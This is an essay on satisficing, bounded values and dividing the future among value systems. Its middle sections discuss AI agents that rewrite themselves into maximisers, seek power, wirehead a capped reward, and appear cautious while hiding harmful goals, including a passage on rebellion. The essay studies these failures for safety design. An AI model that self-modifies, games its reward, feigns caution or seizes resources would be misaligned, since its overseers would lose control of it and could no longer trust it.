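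Slater also examines Richard Yetter Chappell's proposal, which limits how much willpower morality can require in a given situation. Someone who makes little effort may still be acting permissibly, but she must do at least as much good as she could with the effort she is actually making. The proposal forbids pressing the button, since leaving it alone takes no more willpower.

Slater argues that the proposal still fails. A worrying case is someone who finds decent behaviour extremely hard. If a furious man would need more willpower than the limit to stop himself from killing his rival, the theory seems to permit the murder. A defender could set a higher limit for cases of murder, but would then have to explain why without assuming that murder is wrong.

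For someone with a fussy value system, Chappell's proposal also gives up much of what made satisficing attractive. Suppose a donor has decided to give away $1 million, and giving it to one cause takes no more willpower than giving it to another. The proposal limits how hard she must try, but it still requires her to choose the cause that does the most good. If that means the most expected value and her values are linear, she must choose a small chance of settling the stars over a guaranteed benefit to people alive today.

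### Asking for less, or for nothing

Scalar consequentialism ranks acts as better or worse without classing any of them as obligatory, permissible or wrong. On this theory, pressing the button is far worse than leaving it alone, and there is no further question of whether it is allowed. The theory avoids Bradley's objection about bad permissions because it gives no permissions at all. But many people want to say that pressing the button is wrong, and they can't do so if they accept a scalar theory.

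Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that the main insights behind maximising, satisficing and scalar views are compatible because they can answer different questions: what there is most reason to do, what people are obliged to do, and how strong the reasons are. Someone could then think that there is most reason to pursue the best feasible future, that nobody is obliged to devote their life to it, and that each extra galaxy put to good use makes an act better. This seems a sensible description of how many people with linear values live. But it doesn't settle where obligation starts, so the problem of finding a defensible threshold remains.

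It is also doubtful that satisficing makes morality less demanding. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case denies that either satisficing or scalar consequentialism is less demanding than maximising. This could be true of a fixed threshold on outcomes. If humanity is heading for extinction and only a lifetime of exhausting work could secure a common-sense utopia, the threshold requires that work. The threshold is less demanding than maximising only when things are already going well.

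A direct limit on sacrifice looks more promising. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, for example by counting a harm to themselves a thousand times as heavily as a harm to a stranger. But extra weight gives little protection when the stakes are astronomical. Suppose someone could give up her life to raise the chance of wide utopia by one in 10¹⁴. Wide utopia has 10³³ people at any one time, so the expected gain is 10¹⁹ people. Even if she counted her own life a billion times as heavily as anyone else's, the gain would be ten billion times her loss.

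An absolute limit would protect her however much was at stake. *When Enough Is Not Enough* gives reasons to avoid such limits when judging how burdensome a moral theory is. The size of the sacrifice does seem too little to go on by itself, since most people would expect someone to give up more to save a city than to save a garden. But if the limit rises with the stakes, linear values will raise it almost endlessly. Someone who wants people to be free of heavy moral demands therefore has to hold that, past some point, a larger future doesn't increase what we owe it.

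### Armstrong's argument

Satisficing has also attracted people who design artificial agents, because an agent that stops when it has enough seems safer than one that tries to use the whole universe for its purposes. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that such an agent may not be safer.

His example is an agent that makes paperclips and needs an expected total of 9. A 90% chance of having made ten is therefore enough. If such an agent can rewrite its own code, it has a simple way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser. For a utility function U:

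E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U)

This holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows an exception when others punish an agent for being a maximiser. He concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out every version of this trick.

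The title overstates the argument. The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser would usually meet the target, but many other plans might meet it too. Several commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser itself meets the requirement, while remaining a satisficer may not. So the agent has no reason not to become a maximiser, and its behaviour depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans. Armstrong returned to this gap in a 2015 post, which GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* lists as *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

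In at least one case, the agent has a positive reason to change. A commenter called BruceyB imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, on a game show. Depending on a coin toss, the host either gives her 8 paperclips or offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10, which raises her expected total to 9. She therefore has to become a maximiser to reach her target. Another commenter answered that she could instead choose a whole strategy in advance, but then she already behaves like a maximiser in this game.

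### Which satisficer?

The most important dispute in the comments was about what a satisficer is. Armstrong's agent accepts any plan for which min(E[paperclips], 9) is 9. A commenter pointed out that this agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. The commenter thought it more natural for a satisficer to maximise E[min(paperclips, 9)], which ignores any paperclips after the ninth. That agent would prefer making 9 paperclips for certain to taking the gamble, so it would have a good reason not to hand control to an agent that would take it.

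This is the same choice as between a threshold on expected value and a cap on value, but with paperclips instead of utopias. Armstrong answered that the agent with the cap is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The disagreement turned out to be about words and ended there.

A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that maximises E[min(paperclips, 9)] can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that it has nine, so it might count them obsessively, as Armstrong mentions. Likewise, an agent that maximised the probability of one common-sense utopia around a single star might take over every reachable star to protect it. The people there could be safe and happy, but the agent would have used 10²² stars for something that needs only one.

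Requiring expected utility to stay above the threshold permanently doesn't obviously help. Armstrong objects that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its expectations. Stopping the agent from rewriting itself wouldn't be enough either, because it might build a separate maximiser to do the work and leave it running afterwards.

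There is also a more general reason to expect satisficers to gather resources. Suppose an agent could bring about any of four outcomes. Three require it to gain control of more resources, and the fourth requires it to let people switch it off. If only one outcome is good enough, and each is equally likely to be that one, the agent will have to gain control of more resources in three cases out of four. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) develops this kind of argument for a wide class of decision rules. The argument works even if the agent doesn't maximise, as long as a different goal would lead the same agent to a different outcome and most outcomes require power.

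### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a design that limits how hard an agent optimises, whatever its goal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P, which might describe what a sensible person would do. It ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction. The probability of choosing action x is:

Q(x) = P(x) ÷ q if x is in the best fraction, and 0 if it isn't

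*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* also covers ties. If several actions are exactly at the boundary, they share the remaining probability in proportion to P.

The formula puts a limit on harm. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If c(x) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then:

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under P) ÷ q

Suppose one in a million of the things a sensible person might do would cause a disaster. If q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of causing it is at most one in 10,000, even if nobody can tell which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. Someone who searched the heap for the apple that scored best on a faulty test might pick the rotten one.

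The bound becomes much weaker over a series of choices. If the agent quantilizes each of n actions separately, a particular sequence can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q at 10%, six steps can make a disastrous sequence up to a million times as likely.

The bound also applies to good actions. If a sensible person would have a one in a million chance of choosing a plan that puts the stars to their best use, a quantilizer with q at 1% can raise that chance to at most one in 10,000. On an easygoing value system this matters little, because many ordinary plans do nearly as well. On a fussy one, the quantilizer almost always misses the best futures, which is part of why it is safe.

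Recent papers reach different conclusions about whether limited optimisation is worth this kind of loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that maximise an imperfect stand-in for what people want. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. Under certain conditions, an agent of sufficiently limited ability can still improve on the present situation with much less information.

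That result shows that a useful limit can exist, but designers also have to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit as a matter of principle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that bad solutions usually take more optimisation to find than good ones. However, it expects a uniform limit to make agents significantly worse at planning and carrying out tasks, so it doesn't expect the benefit to justify the loss in performance.

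### Aiming for an exact amount

An agent that needs at least 9 paperclips may still make as many as possible. An aspiration-based agent's target rules this out, because the expected total must equal a certain number. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested a similar target, a range of 8 to 11 paperclips. A maximiser would overshoot the range, so the agent would have a reason not to become one.

The simplest algorithm of this kind assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its surroundings. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach from every situation and after every action. As long as the target is between the lowest and highest totals for the starting situation, the agent can meet it by repeating these steps:

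1. Pick one action that can deliver an expected total no higher than the current target, and another that can deliver one no lower. Give each action its own target, as close to the current one as its range allows.
2. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal to the current target.
3. After acting, see where the chosen action's target was within that action's range. Set the next target at the same relative position in the range for the new situation.

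Suppose an agent wants an expected total of three apples, and the market sells them in packs of three, with a limit of two packs. If the agent walks, it is sure to arrive, so its expected total can range from 3 to 6. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, so the range is 2 to 4. A target of 3 is at the bottom of the range for walking, so an agent that walks buys one pack.

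On the bus, the same target is halfway up the range, so an agent that arrives in time has a new target of 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. It tosses a fair coin to decide between one pack and two. Overall, an agent that takes the bus ends up with zero, three or six apples, each with probability one third, and the expected total is again three.

Both plans meet the target exactly, so the designer can choose between them on other grounds, such as which plan's results vary less. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to agents with several targets at once.

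The designer has to use this freedom well, because an exact target for expected value doesn't exclude extreme plans. An agent told to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could meet the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. An agent with a target of exactly 1 unit of expected value could choose the one in 10²⁴ gamble from the table, which meets the target but would almost certainly end in human extinction.

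### Trained agents with limited appetites

These designs assume that an agent follows the rule its designers write down. Most current agents learn their behaviour through training, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that training a model to maximise a reward doesn't guarantee that it will. The same problem can arise when the reward has a limit.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments with a "satiation" reward, which agents earn by relieving simulated needs and whose total has a provable limit. The agents learned through PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. In both tasks, they learned to trigger the reward directly (wireheading). They finished with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more at every setting checked. Agents that could satisfy their own needs this way did worse than agents with no satiation reward. A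 modest penalty for resetting their needs was enough to get them to solve the tasks again.

The limit capped every agent's reward, as intended, but it didn't make the agents do anything useful. Two tasks and one training method are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but they are enough to refute the idea that a limited reward removes the incentive to cheat.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) try to make agents prefer safe options instead. They wrote a description of a character with constant absolute risk aversion towards resources, so its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has.

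A standard formula for this attitude is 1 − e⁻ᵃˣ, where x is the amount of resources and a is the degree of caution. When a is 1, this is the exponential curve from the discussion of capped value, and one unit is worth 0.63. An agent with harmful goals would then accept a deal that gave it one unit rather than attempt a rebellion with less than a 63% chance of success, even if success would win it 10²⁴ units. With linear values, it would rebel if the chance were higher than one in 10²⁴.

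Dhoot and colleagues trained language models to adopt this character without showing them the format of the choices in the test benchmark. The models did about as well on the benchmark as models trained directly on it. On unfamiliar kinds of choices, two of the four models did better with character training than with direct training. The choice of model and the amount of training text made the most difference.

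These results are an encouraging sign that a cautious disposition can spread beyond the examples used to teach it. But a model that picks the safe option in a written test hasn't turned down real power, and an agent with harmful goals might have reason to look cautious until it had a good chance of winning.

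## Sharing the future between value systems

An agent that would take one unit of resources rather than attempt a rebellion leaves almost everything for others. People with conflicting values could share the future in a similar way if some of them need only a little of it. How well this works depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to each group, and how much each group minds what the others do with their share.

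### Mixing two values

Stuart Armstrong, who argued that satisficers want to become maximisers, has also suggested that a wide range of compromises between values would be acceptable. His example is an AI that maximises:

U(q) = q × Uₚ + (1 − q) × Uₕ

Uₚ measures how well the future satisfies people's preferences, Uₕ measures their pleasure, and q is the weight on preferences. With q at 5%, people would generally be happy, and would get what they prefer as long as it didn't make them unhappy. With q at 95%, they would get what they prefer unless it caused them enormous misery. These settings could lead to very different outcomes over the whole future of the universe, but Armstrong thinks none of them would be a disaster, and that few people would risk the universe's survival to move q within that range. He sees more danger in values outside that range. With q close to 0, people would be happy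 but their preferences would not matter. With q close to 1, they might get everything they prefer and always be miserable.

A commenter asked why 5% isn't already too close to 0. If lowering q from 100% to 5% halves Uₚ, and Uₚ is the correct measure of value, then the change is as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything.

Armstrong admitted that his argument was loose. He replied that no value of q is the true one, because human preferences are underdefined and partly contradictory. People also dislike losses much more than they welcome gains. He concluded that a mixture describes human preferences better than any extreme does, and that every preference should have some influence on the future. He conceded that the difference between 1% and 5% may not mean much.

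This reply is reasonable for someone whose own values are a mixture, but it doesn't help someone who is confident that only one of the two measures is right. A weighted sum may also give some preferences no influence, depending on how value grows with resources, which Armstrong's example doesn't specify.

Suppose a share x of all resources goes to satisfying preferences and the rest goes to pleasure. If each measure is simply equal to its share, the sum is:

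qx + (1 − q)(1 − x) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)x

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end. If q is above one half, everything goes to preferences, and if q is below one half, everything goes to pleasure. All divisions are equally good only when q is exactly one half. A value system with a weight of 5% therefore gets nothing, the same as one with a weight of 0, and moving q from 49% to 51% would switch the entire universe from pleasure to preferences. The switching point also depends on the choice of units. Counting each unit of pleasure as two moves it from one half to two thirds.

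If each measure is instead the logarithm of its share, the sum is q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x). It is highest where q/x = (1 − q)/(1 − x), so x = q, and a value system with a weight of 5% gets 5% of the resources. The same division maximises x^q × (1 − x)^(1 − q), a weighted version of the bargain that the mathematician John Nash proposed for two parties who would get nothing without an agreement. Two groups with linear values could therefore reach this division by bargaining, even though maximising a weighted sum of their values would never produce it.

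A guaranteed share isn't enough for a fussy value system, however. On a linear view, 5% of the resources at their best use scores only 0.05. If value grows as ln(1 + units), as in the logarithmic example from the discussion of caps, 5% of 10²⁴ units scores about 0.95. These are the results when q is 5%:

| Rule for dividing resources | Share for preferences | Score for preferences | Score for pleasure |
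|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of linear values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear values, with 5% guaranteed | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum of logarithmic values | 5% | 0.95 | About 1 |

Armstrong's claim that everything between 5% and 95% is acceptable fits the bottom row. The commenter's worry fits the other two.

Two groups can share the future with almost no loss to either even if only one of their values levels off. Suppose one group has a capped view, on which n stars are worth n/(1 + n), and the other has a linear view. If the capped view has weight q, the weighted sum is highest when the first group gets √(10²² × q/(1 − q)) − 1 stars. That is about 23 billion stars if q is 5%, 100 billion if q is 50%, and 440 billion if q is 95%. A single galaxy can hold that many stars. Both groups score above 0.9999999999 in all three cases, so the choice of q hardly matters.

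### Keeping one galaxy

Bostrom proposed a similar division in his book *Superintelligence*, where he considered an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were the correct morality, the AI might convert the whole universe into hedonium. Everyone would probably die, since running human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom preferred to leave the Milky Way to humans and animals and turn the rest into hedonium.

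On a linear view, giving up one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies loses one part in 20 billion of the possible value, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. An average galaxy contains 5 × 10¹¹ of the 10²² reachable stars. On a view that caps the difference humanity makes, a common-sense utopia around every star in one such galaxy is within a few trillionths of the best possible score.

Bostrom accepted that people who prefer this division don't put morality above everything else, but thought they could still give it great weight. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the loss is still vast in absolute terms. He argues that what happens outside the Milky Way is irrelevant because the choice affects only what happens within it. Whoever makes the choice might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would be far worse than any immoral act in history. He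 compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy, and says he doesn't know what he would do.

Haggstrom is right that a total utilitarian who already controlled everything would keep the Milky Way for hedonium. On a linear view, each of its stars is worth as much as a star anywhere else, and leaving the galaxy to humans wastes about 50 trillion units in the worked examples. But if sharing makes humans less likely to resist, and so raises the probability of putting the other galaxies to their best use by more than 5 × 10⁻¹¹, it has a higher expected value than refusing to share. A total utilitarian who has to deal with other people therefore has a strong reason to offer them the galaxy.

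### Sharing with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make the same kind of offer to beings that don't exist yet. They call a mind a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind could think thousands of times faster than a human, need far less energy, or feel pleasures beyond the human range. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would yield 120 times as much life.

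"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies, which give all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. It estimates that the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second for a total utilitarian. From an ordinary human perspective, the third is perhaps more than 90% as good as the first, because future wealth would be so great.

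The table scores these policies assuming that super-beneficiaries get 100 units out of each star and humans get 1. The last two columns are for people who care only about human lives.

| Policy | Total utilitarian view | Human lives, capped | Human lives, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | About 1 | 0.0001 |

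The compromise depends on whether an ordinary human perspective is closer to the capped column than to the linear one. Someone who wants as many humans as possible would count the compromise as a 99.99% loss.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the arrangement stable once both groups exist. Digital minds could multiply until they vastly outnumbered humans, and democratic principles would then give them control over taxes and property. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same.

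It is less clear that it would be right to limit digital minds and design them to accept a smaller share. Shulman and Bostrom test such arrangements by asking whether we would accept similar rules for humans in the same position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births or require parents to post a bond for each child's support. If people could copy themselves, the original might have to share a single vote with the copies. By this test, some limits on digital minds look fair. But many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to make their children content with a smaller share, and the same objection seems to apply to designing digital minds to accept one.

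### Moral trade

Two groups that already hold some resources can improve on the starting division by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each gives up little and thinks the deal makes the world better.

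Even people with opposite aims can gain from trade. Ord imagines two people who are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign, one for gun control and the other against it. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they both give to Oxfam instead. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main American parties in this way and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place.

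A trade has to leave both sides better off, which raises a problem for dividing the stars. Suppose a group with a capped view and a group with a linear view each start with half the universe. The linear group would gain a great deal from the other half. But the capped group already has almost everything it wants, so offering it more stars would not persuade it to trade.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to their essay on fussiness, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine how far such bargains could take humanity towards a mostly-great future. They point out that groups may differ about when and where they want resources, as well as how much. One group might want wealth soon, to help people alive now, or care especially about our own solar system. Another might be just as happy with distant galaxies in a billion years. The patient group can give up early or nearby resources, which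 are a tiny part of the whole, in exchange for later or more distant ones. In this way even a small minority with linear values could end up with most of the universe.

*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests two possible trading partners. On the "humanity forever" view, great futures have recognisably human values. On the "Worthy Successor" view, which the discussion associates with Dan Faggella, great futures must be radically different from humanity today. Supporters of the two views could live in separate galaxies, provided the "humanity forever" group doesn't need most of the universe to be human and doesn't mind who lives in the rest.

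Trading partners also have to trust each other. Victoria can't watch Paul at every meal, but Ord suggests that people in her position could check records or require a deposit that anyone who breaks the deal would lose. It is harder to know whether Paul would have become a vegetarian anyway. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, superintelligent AI might make contracts unbreakable, which would solve the problem of checking on Paul's meals but would not show Victoria what he would have eaten without the deal.

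Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour. Someone might start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could reduce the benefits of moral trade but is unlikely to make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they strongly believed made things worse.

He accepts that a trade both sides welcome may still make the world worse according to the correct moral view, if there is one. He doubts this would happen often, because people's views probably at least cluster near the correct one. This is reassuring on an easygoing value system, but on a fussy one a future close to the target can still miss most of the value, so trades between people who are nearly right might achieve little.

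### Who would be bargaining?

If nearly everyone came to hold the correct view and wanted to act on it, bargaining would hardly be necessary. Even a dictator might work out what was best and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such widespread agreement is unlikely. They are more hopeful that a minority of at least one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, will hold the correct view and want to act on it.

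They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Even two hedonists might disagree about which kinds of brain produce pleasure most efficiently. If there are objective moral facts, people might agree on them but dislike them too much to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would agree on every detail.

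Wealth might help, since rich people run out of useful things to buy for themselves and could spend the rest on others, but the evidence so far is weak. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It puts their giving at around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Very rich people could also have selfish wants that never level off, such as owning more galaxies than a rival or living twice as long.

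These people would compete directly with those who hold a linear moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one in a thousand people has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, these altruists will be about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences. If everyone else sells their distant galaxies and the buyers are equally wealthy, the altruists get about 1% of the universe. To get half, they would have to be 5% of the whole population. Even half would be enough for a mostly-great future only if all the altruists held the correct view.

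The outcome of the bargaining also depends on who has power. If a hundred rulers made all the decisions, and one person in a million held the correct view, the chance that at least one ruler held it would be about one in 10,000. A democracy would include more views, but the majority could ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this danger with today's drug laws.

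People who bargain now might be satisfied with goods they will soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, anything more they want may be something they value linearly, which is much harder to satisfy. People today also don't know what they would believe after long reflection, so they might agree to a fair procedure that they would later reject. Both points favour making some agreements early, though an early agreement could lock in a mistake.

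### Threats

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If Bob agrees, she may use the resources for something he thinks is worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

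Whether Alice is making a threat or offering an ordinary moral trade can depend on what she would have done otherwise. If she already planned to mistreat the animals for profit, Bob is buying an improvement, but if she made the plan only so that he would pay her to drop it, she is extorting him. Threats are therefore harder to prevent because, as Ord describes, it is difficult to know what someone would have done without a deal. Current law forbids threats of violence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt whether any legal system that reliably prevented threats like Alice's would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

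They calculate how much damage such threats could do if people spent 1% of all resources on carrying them out. If bads count as much as goods, the future is worth at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count a hundred times as much, it could be worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. People with the correct view might also be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat.

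The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column assumes that people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

| Correct view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Capped, goods minus bads, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Yes |
| Capped, goods minus bads, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Yes |
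| Capped, goods and bads separate | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Yes |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely if few other views are compatible with it | No |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | No |

The right-hand column seems too optimistic about views that count goods and bads separately, because threats are only one source of bads. On a view with low separate limits, one star's worth of suffering from accidents, neglect or cruelty would still halve the score.

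MacAskill still thinks the case for deliberate effort and trade justifies more optimism than fussiness alone would suggest. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely.

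### When both sides want the whole universe

Suppose one group has a linear view on which only pleasure matters, and another has a linear view on which only wisdom matters. If each thinks the other's goods are worthless, each group's score equals its share of the universe, and the two scores always add up to 1. The future can be mostly great for both groups only if each gets exactly half. With three such groups, at least one must score below half, and if they share the universe equally, all three do.

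Tossing a coin for the whole universe is no better than splitting it, since a 50% chance of everything is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed half. In Ord's account, a lottery can be useful when people achieve more by working together on one project. If a single plan for the whole universe would produce 10% more than two separate plans, the coin toss would be worth 0.55 to each side rather than 0.5. If the two groups would otherwise waste a fifth of their resources fighting, avoiding war would raise each side's score from 0.4 to 0.5.

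To do much better, they need something they both value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good, and give the example of a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Armstrong makes a similar point about his own mixture, which would need no compromise if people could take an effective happy pill and still satisfy all their preferences.

Suppose a hybrid arrangement yields a fraction h of the best possible result on both views. If h is 0.9 and the groups start with equal shares, using the hybrid everywhere raises both scores from 0.5 to 0.9. A small minority gains much less. If one group starts with 99% of the universe and won't accept a lower score, the hybrid can cover at most a share t, where:

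1 − t(1 − h) = 0.99

If the hybrid is 90% as good as the best on both views (h = 0.9), then t is 0.1 and the minority's score rises from 0.01 to 0.09. For the minority's score to reach 0.5, the hybrid would have to be about 98% as good as the best on both views.

It is hard to know whether such an arrangement exists. In the earlier example of a fat-tailed distribution, about one use in a thousand is at least half as good as the best. If the two views ranked uses independently, about one use in a million would meet that standard on both. People would search deliberately for uses that satisfy both views, so this rarity matters less than the possibility that the two goods compete for the same energy. Any computation that adds to wisdom but not to pleasure lowers the pleasure produced per joule, and a hedonist would want to remove it.

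Views that look alike can be especially hard to combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care above all about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie could worship in a way that also protects nature, which Claudia would value, but no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

### When small bads spoil everything

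Views that are very sensitive to bads create the opposite problem, because their supporters need little for themselves but care about what happens around every star. Suppose people build common-sense utopias throughout the Milky Way and put every other galaxy to its best use. The table shows how this shared future scores with no bads and with bads equal to one common-sense utopia.

| View | No bads | One unit of bads |
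|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian, linear | About 1 | About 1 |
| Capped, goods minus bads | About 1 | About 1 |
| Capped, goods and bads separate | About 1 | About 0.5 |
| Linear, counting only human lives | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Giving the third group another galaxy wouldn't help, since it already has more goods than it needs. It would want a promise that nobody will produce significant suffering anywhere, and the linear group might gain by agreeing. Suppose keeping the promise would lower the linear group's output by 1%. If the third group starts with a share s of the universe, it could keep a hundred stars and give the linear group the rest in exchange for the promise. The linear group's score would rise from 1 − s to about 0.99, so it gains if s is more than about 1%.

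Keeping the promise would be much harder than agreeing to it. For the future to score at least 0.9 on the third group's view, it can contain only about a tenth of a unit of bads among 10²² stars. A single settlement that broke the agreement could exceed that amount, and it might be so far away that news of it would take billions of years to arrive. If the group's view puts no limit on how much bads can subtract, a few such settlements would make the future worse than extinction.

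A strict negative utilitarian has even less use for a galaxy of her own, because she thinks nothing in it could have positive value. She would give up her whole share to reduce suffering elsewhere, so other groups might find her the easiest partner to satisfy. But anyone willing to create suffering could also demand that share in exchange for not doing so.

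## Deciding when unsure which view is right

Groups with different values can bargain over the stars, but a single person who is unsure which values are right has nobody to bargain with. A natural method for her is to average each option's scores across the theories she takes seriously, weighting each score by her credence in the theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be correct.

### An average of three theories

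Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with three utilitarian theories, giving each a credence of one third. The first has no cap on value, the second caps it above and below, and the third caps it only above, at the same level as the second.

| Future | Uncapped | Capped above and below | Capped above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
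| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is:

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533

On this average, it only just counts as mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options:

| Option | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

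They give no separate value for dystopia. If it means the worst feasible future, the scores are:

| Theory | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Capped above and below | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Capped above only | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The safety-focused option scores much higher than the upside-focused one, which comes out far worse than extinction. Almost all of the difference comes from the −10,000 that the theory with no lower cap assigns to dystopia. If it assigned −3 instead, the upside-focused option would be very slightly better. At −10,000, a credence of about one in 1,800 in that theory is enough to favor the safety-focused option, even for someone who is nearly sure that value has no cap at all.

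### Why the scale is arbitrary

The averages assume that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories, because the table sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for each.

Nothing in the theories supports a particular comparison between their values. A theory's ranking of gambles can show that one gap in value is twice as large as another on that theory, but not how either gap compares with one on a different theory, because the ranking stays the same if we multiply all the theory's values by 10 or by a million. But when we weigh the theories together, multiplying one theory's values by a million would let that theory settle nearly every choice.

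Anyone who wants to average therefore has to choose something for the theories to have in common. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several possibilities besides the gap between extinction and the best feasible future:

- The gap between the worst and best feasible futures is the same on every theory. This is a form of range normalisation.
- The gap between the worst feasible future and extinction is the same.
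- The values of possible futures have the same variance on every theory, given some fixed probability distribution over those futures. They credit this method to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord.
- Pairwise comparison looks for something on which two theories plausibly agree, then links the pairs into a common scale.

Whatever the method, MacAskill and Moorhouse want a scale that stays fixed from one decision to the next. If the scale changed with the options available, someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

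The values above are enough to calculate the results of every method except equal variance. Each row below has its own units, so the two options can be compared within a row but not between rows. The last column gives the value of common-sense utopia on the combined scale, where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

| What the theories share | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia |
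|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −332.7 | 0.53 |
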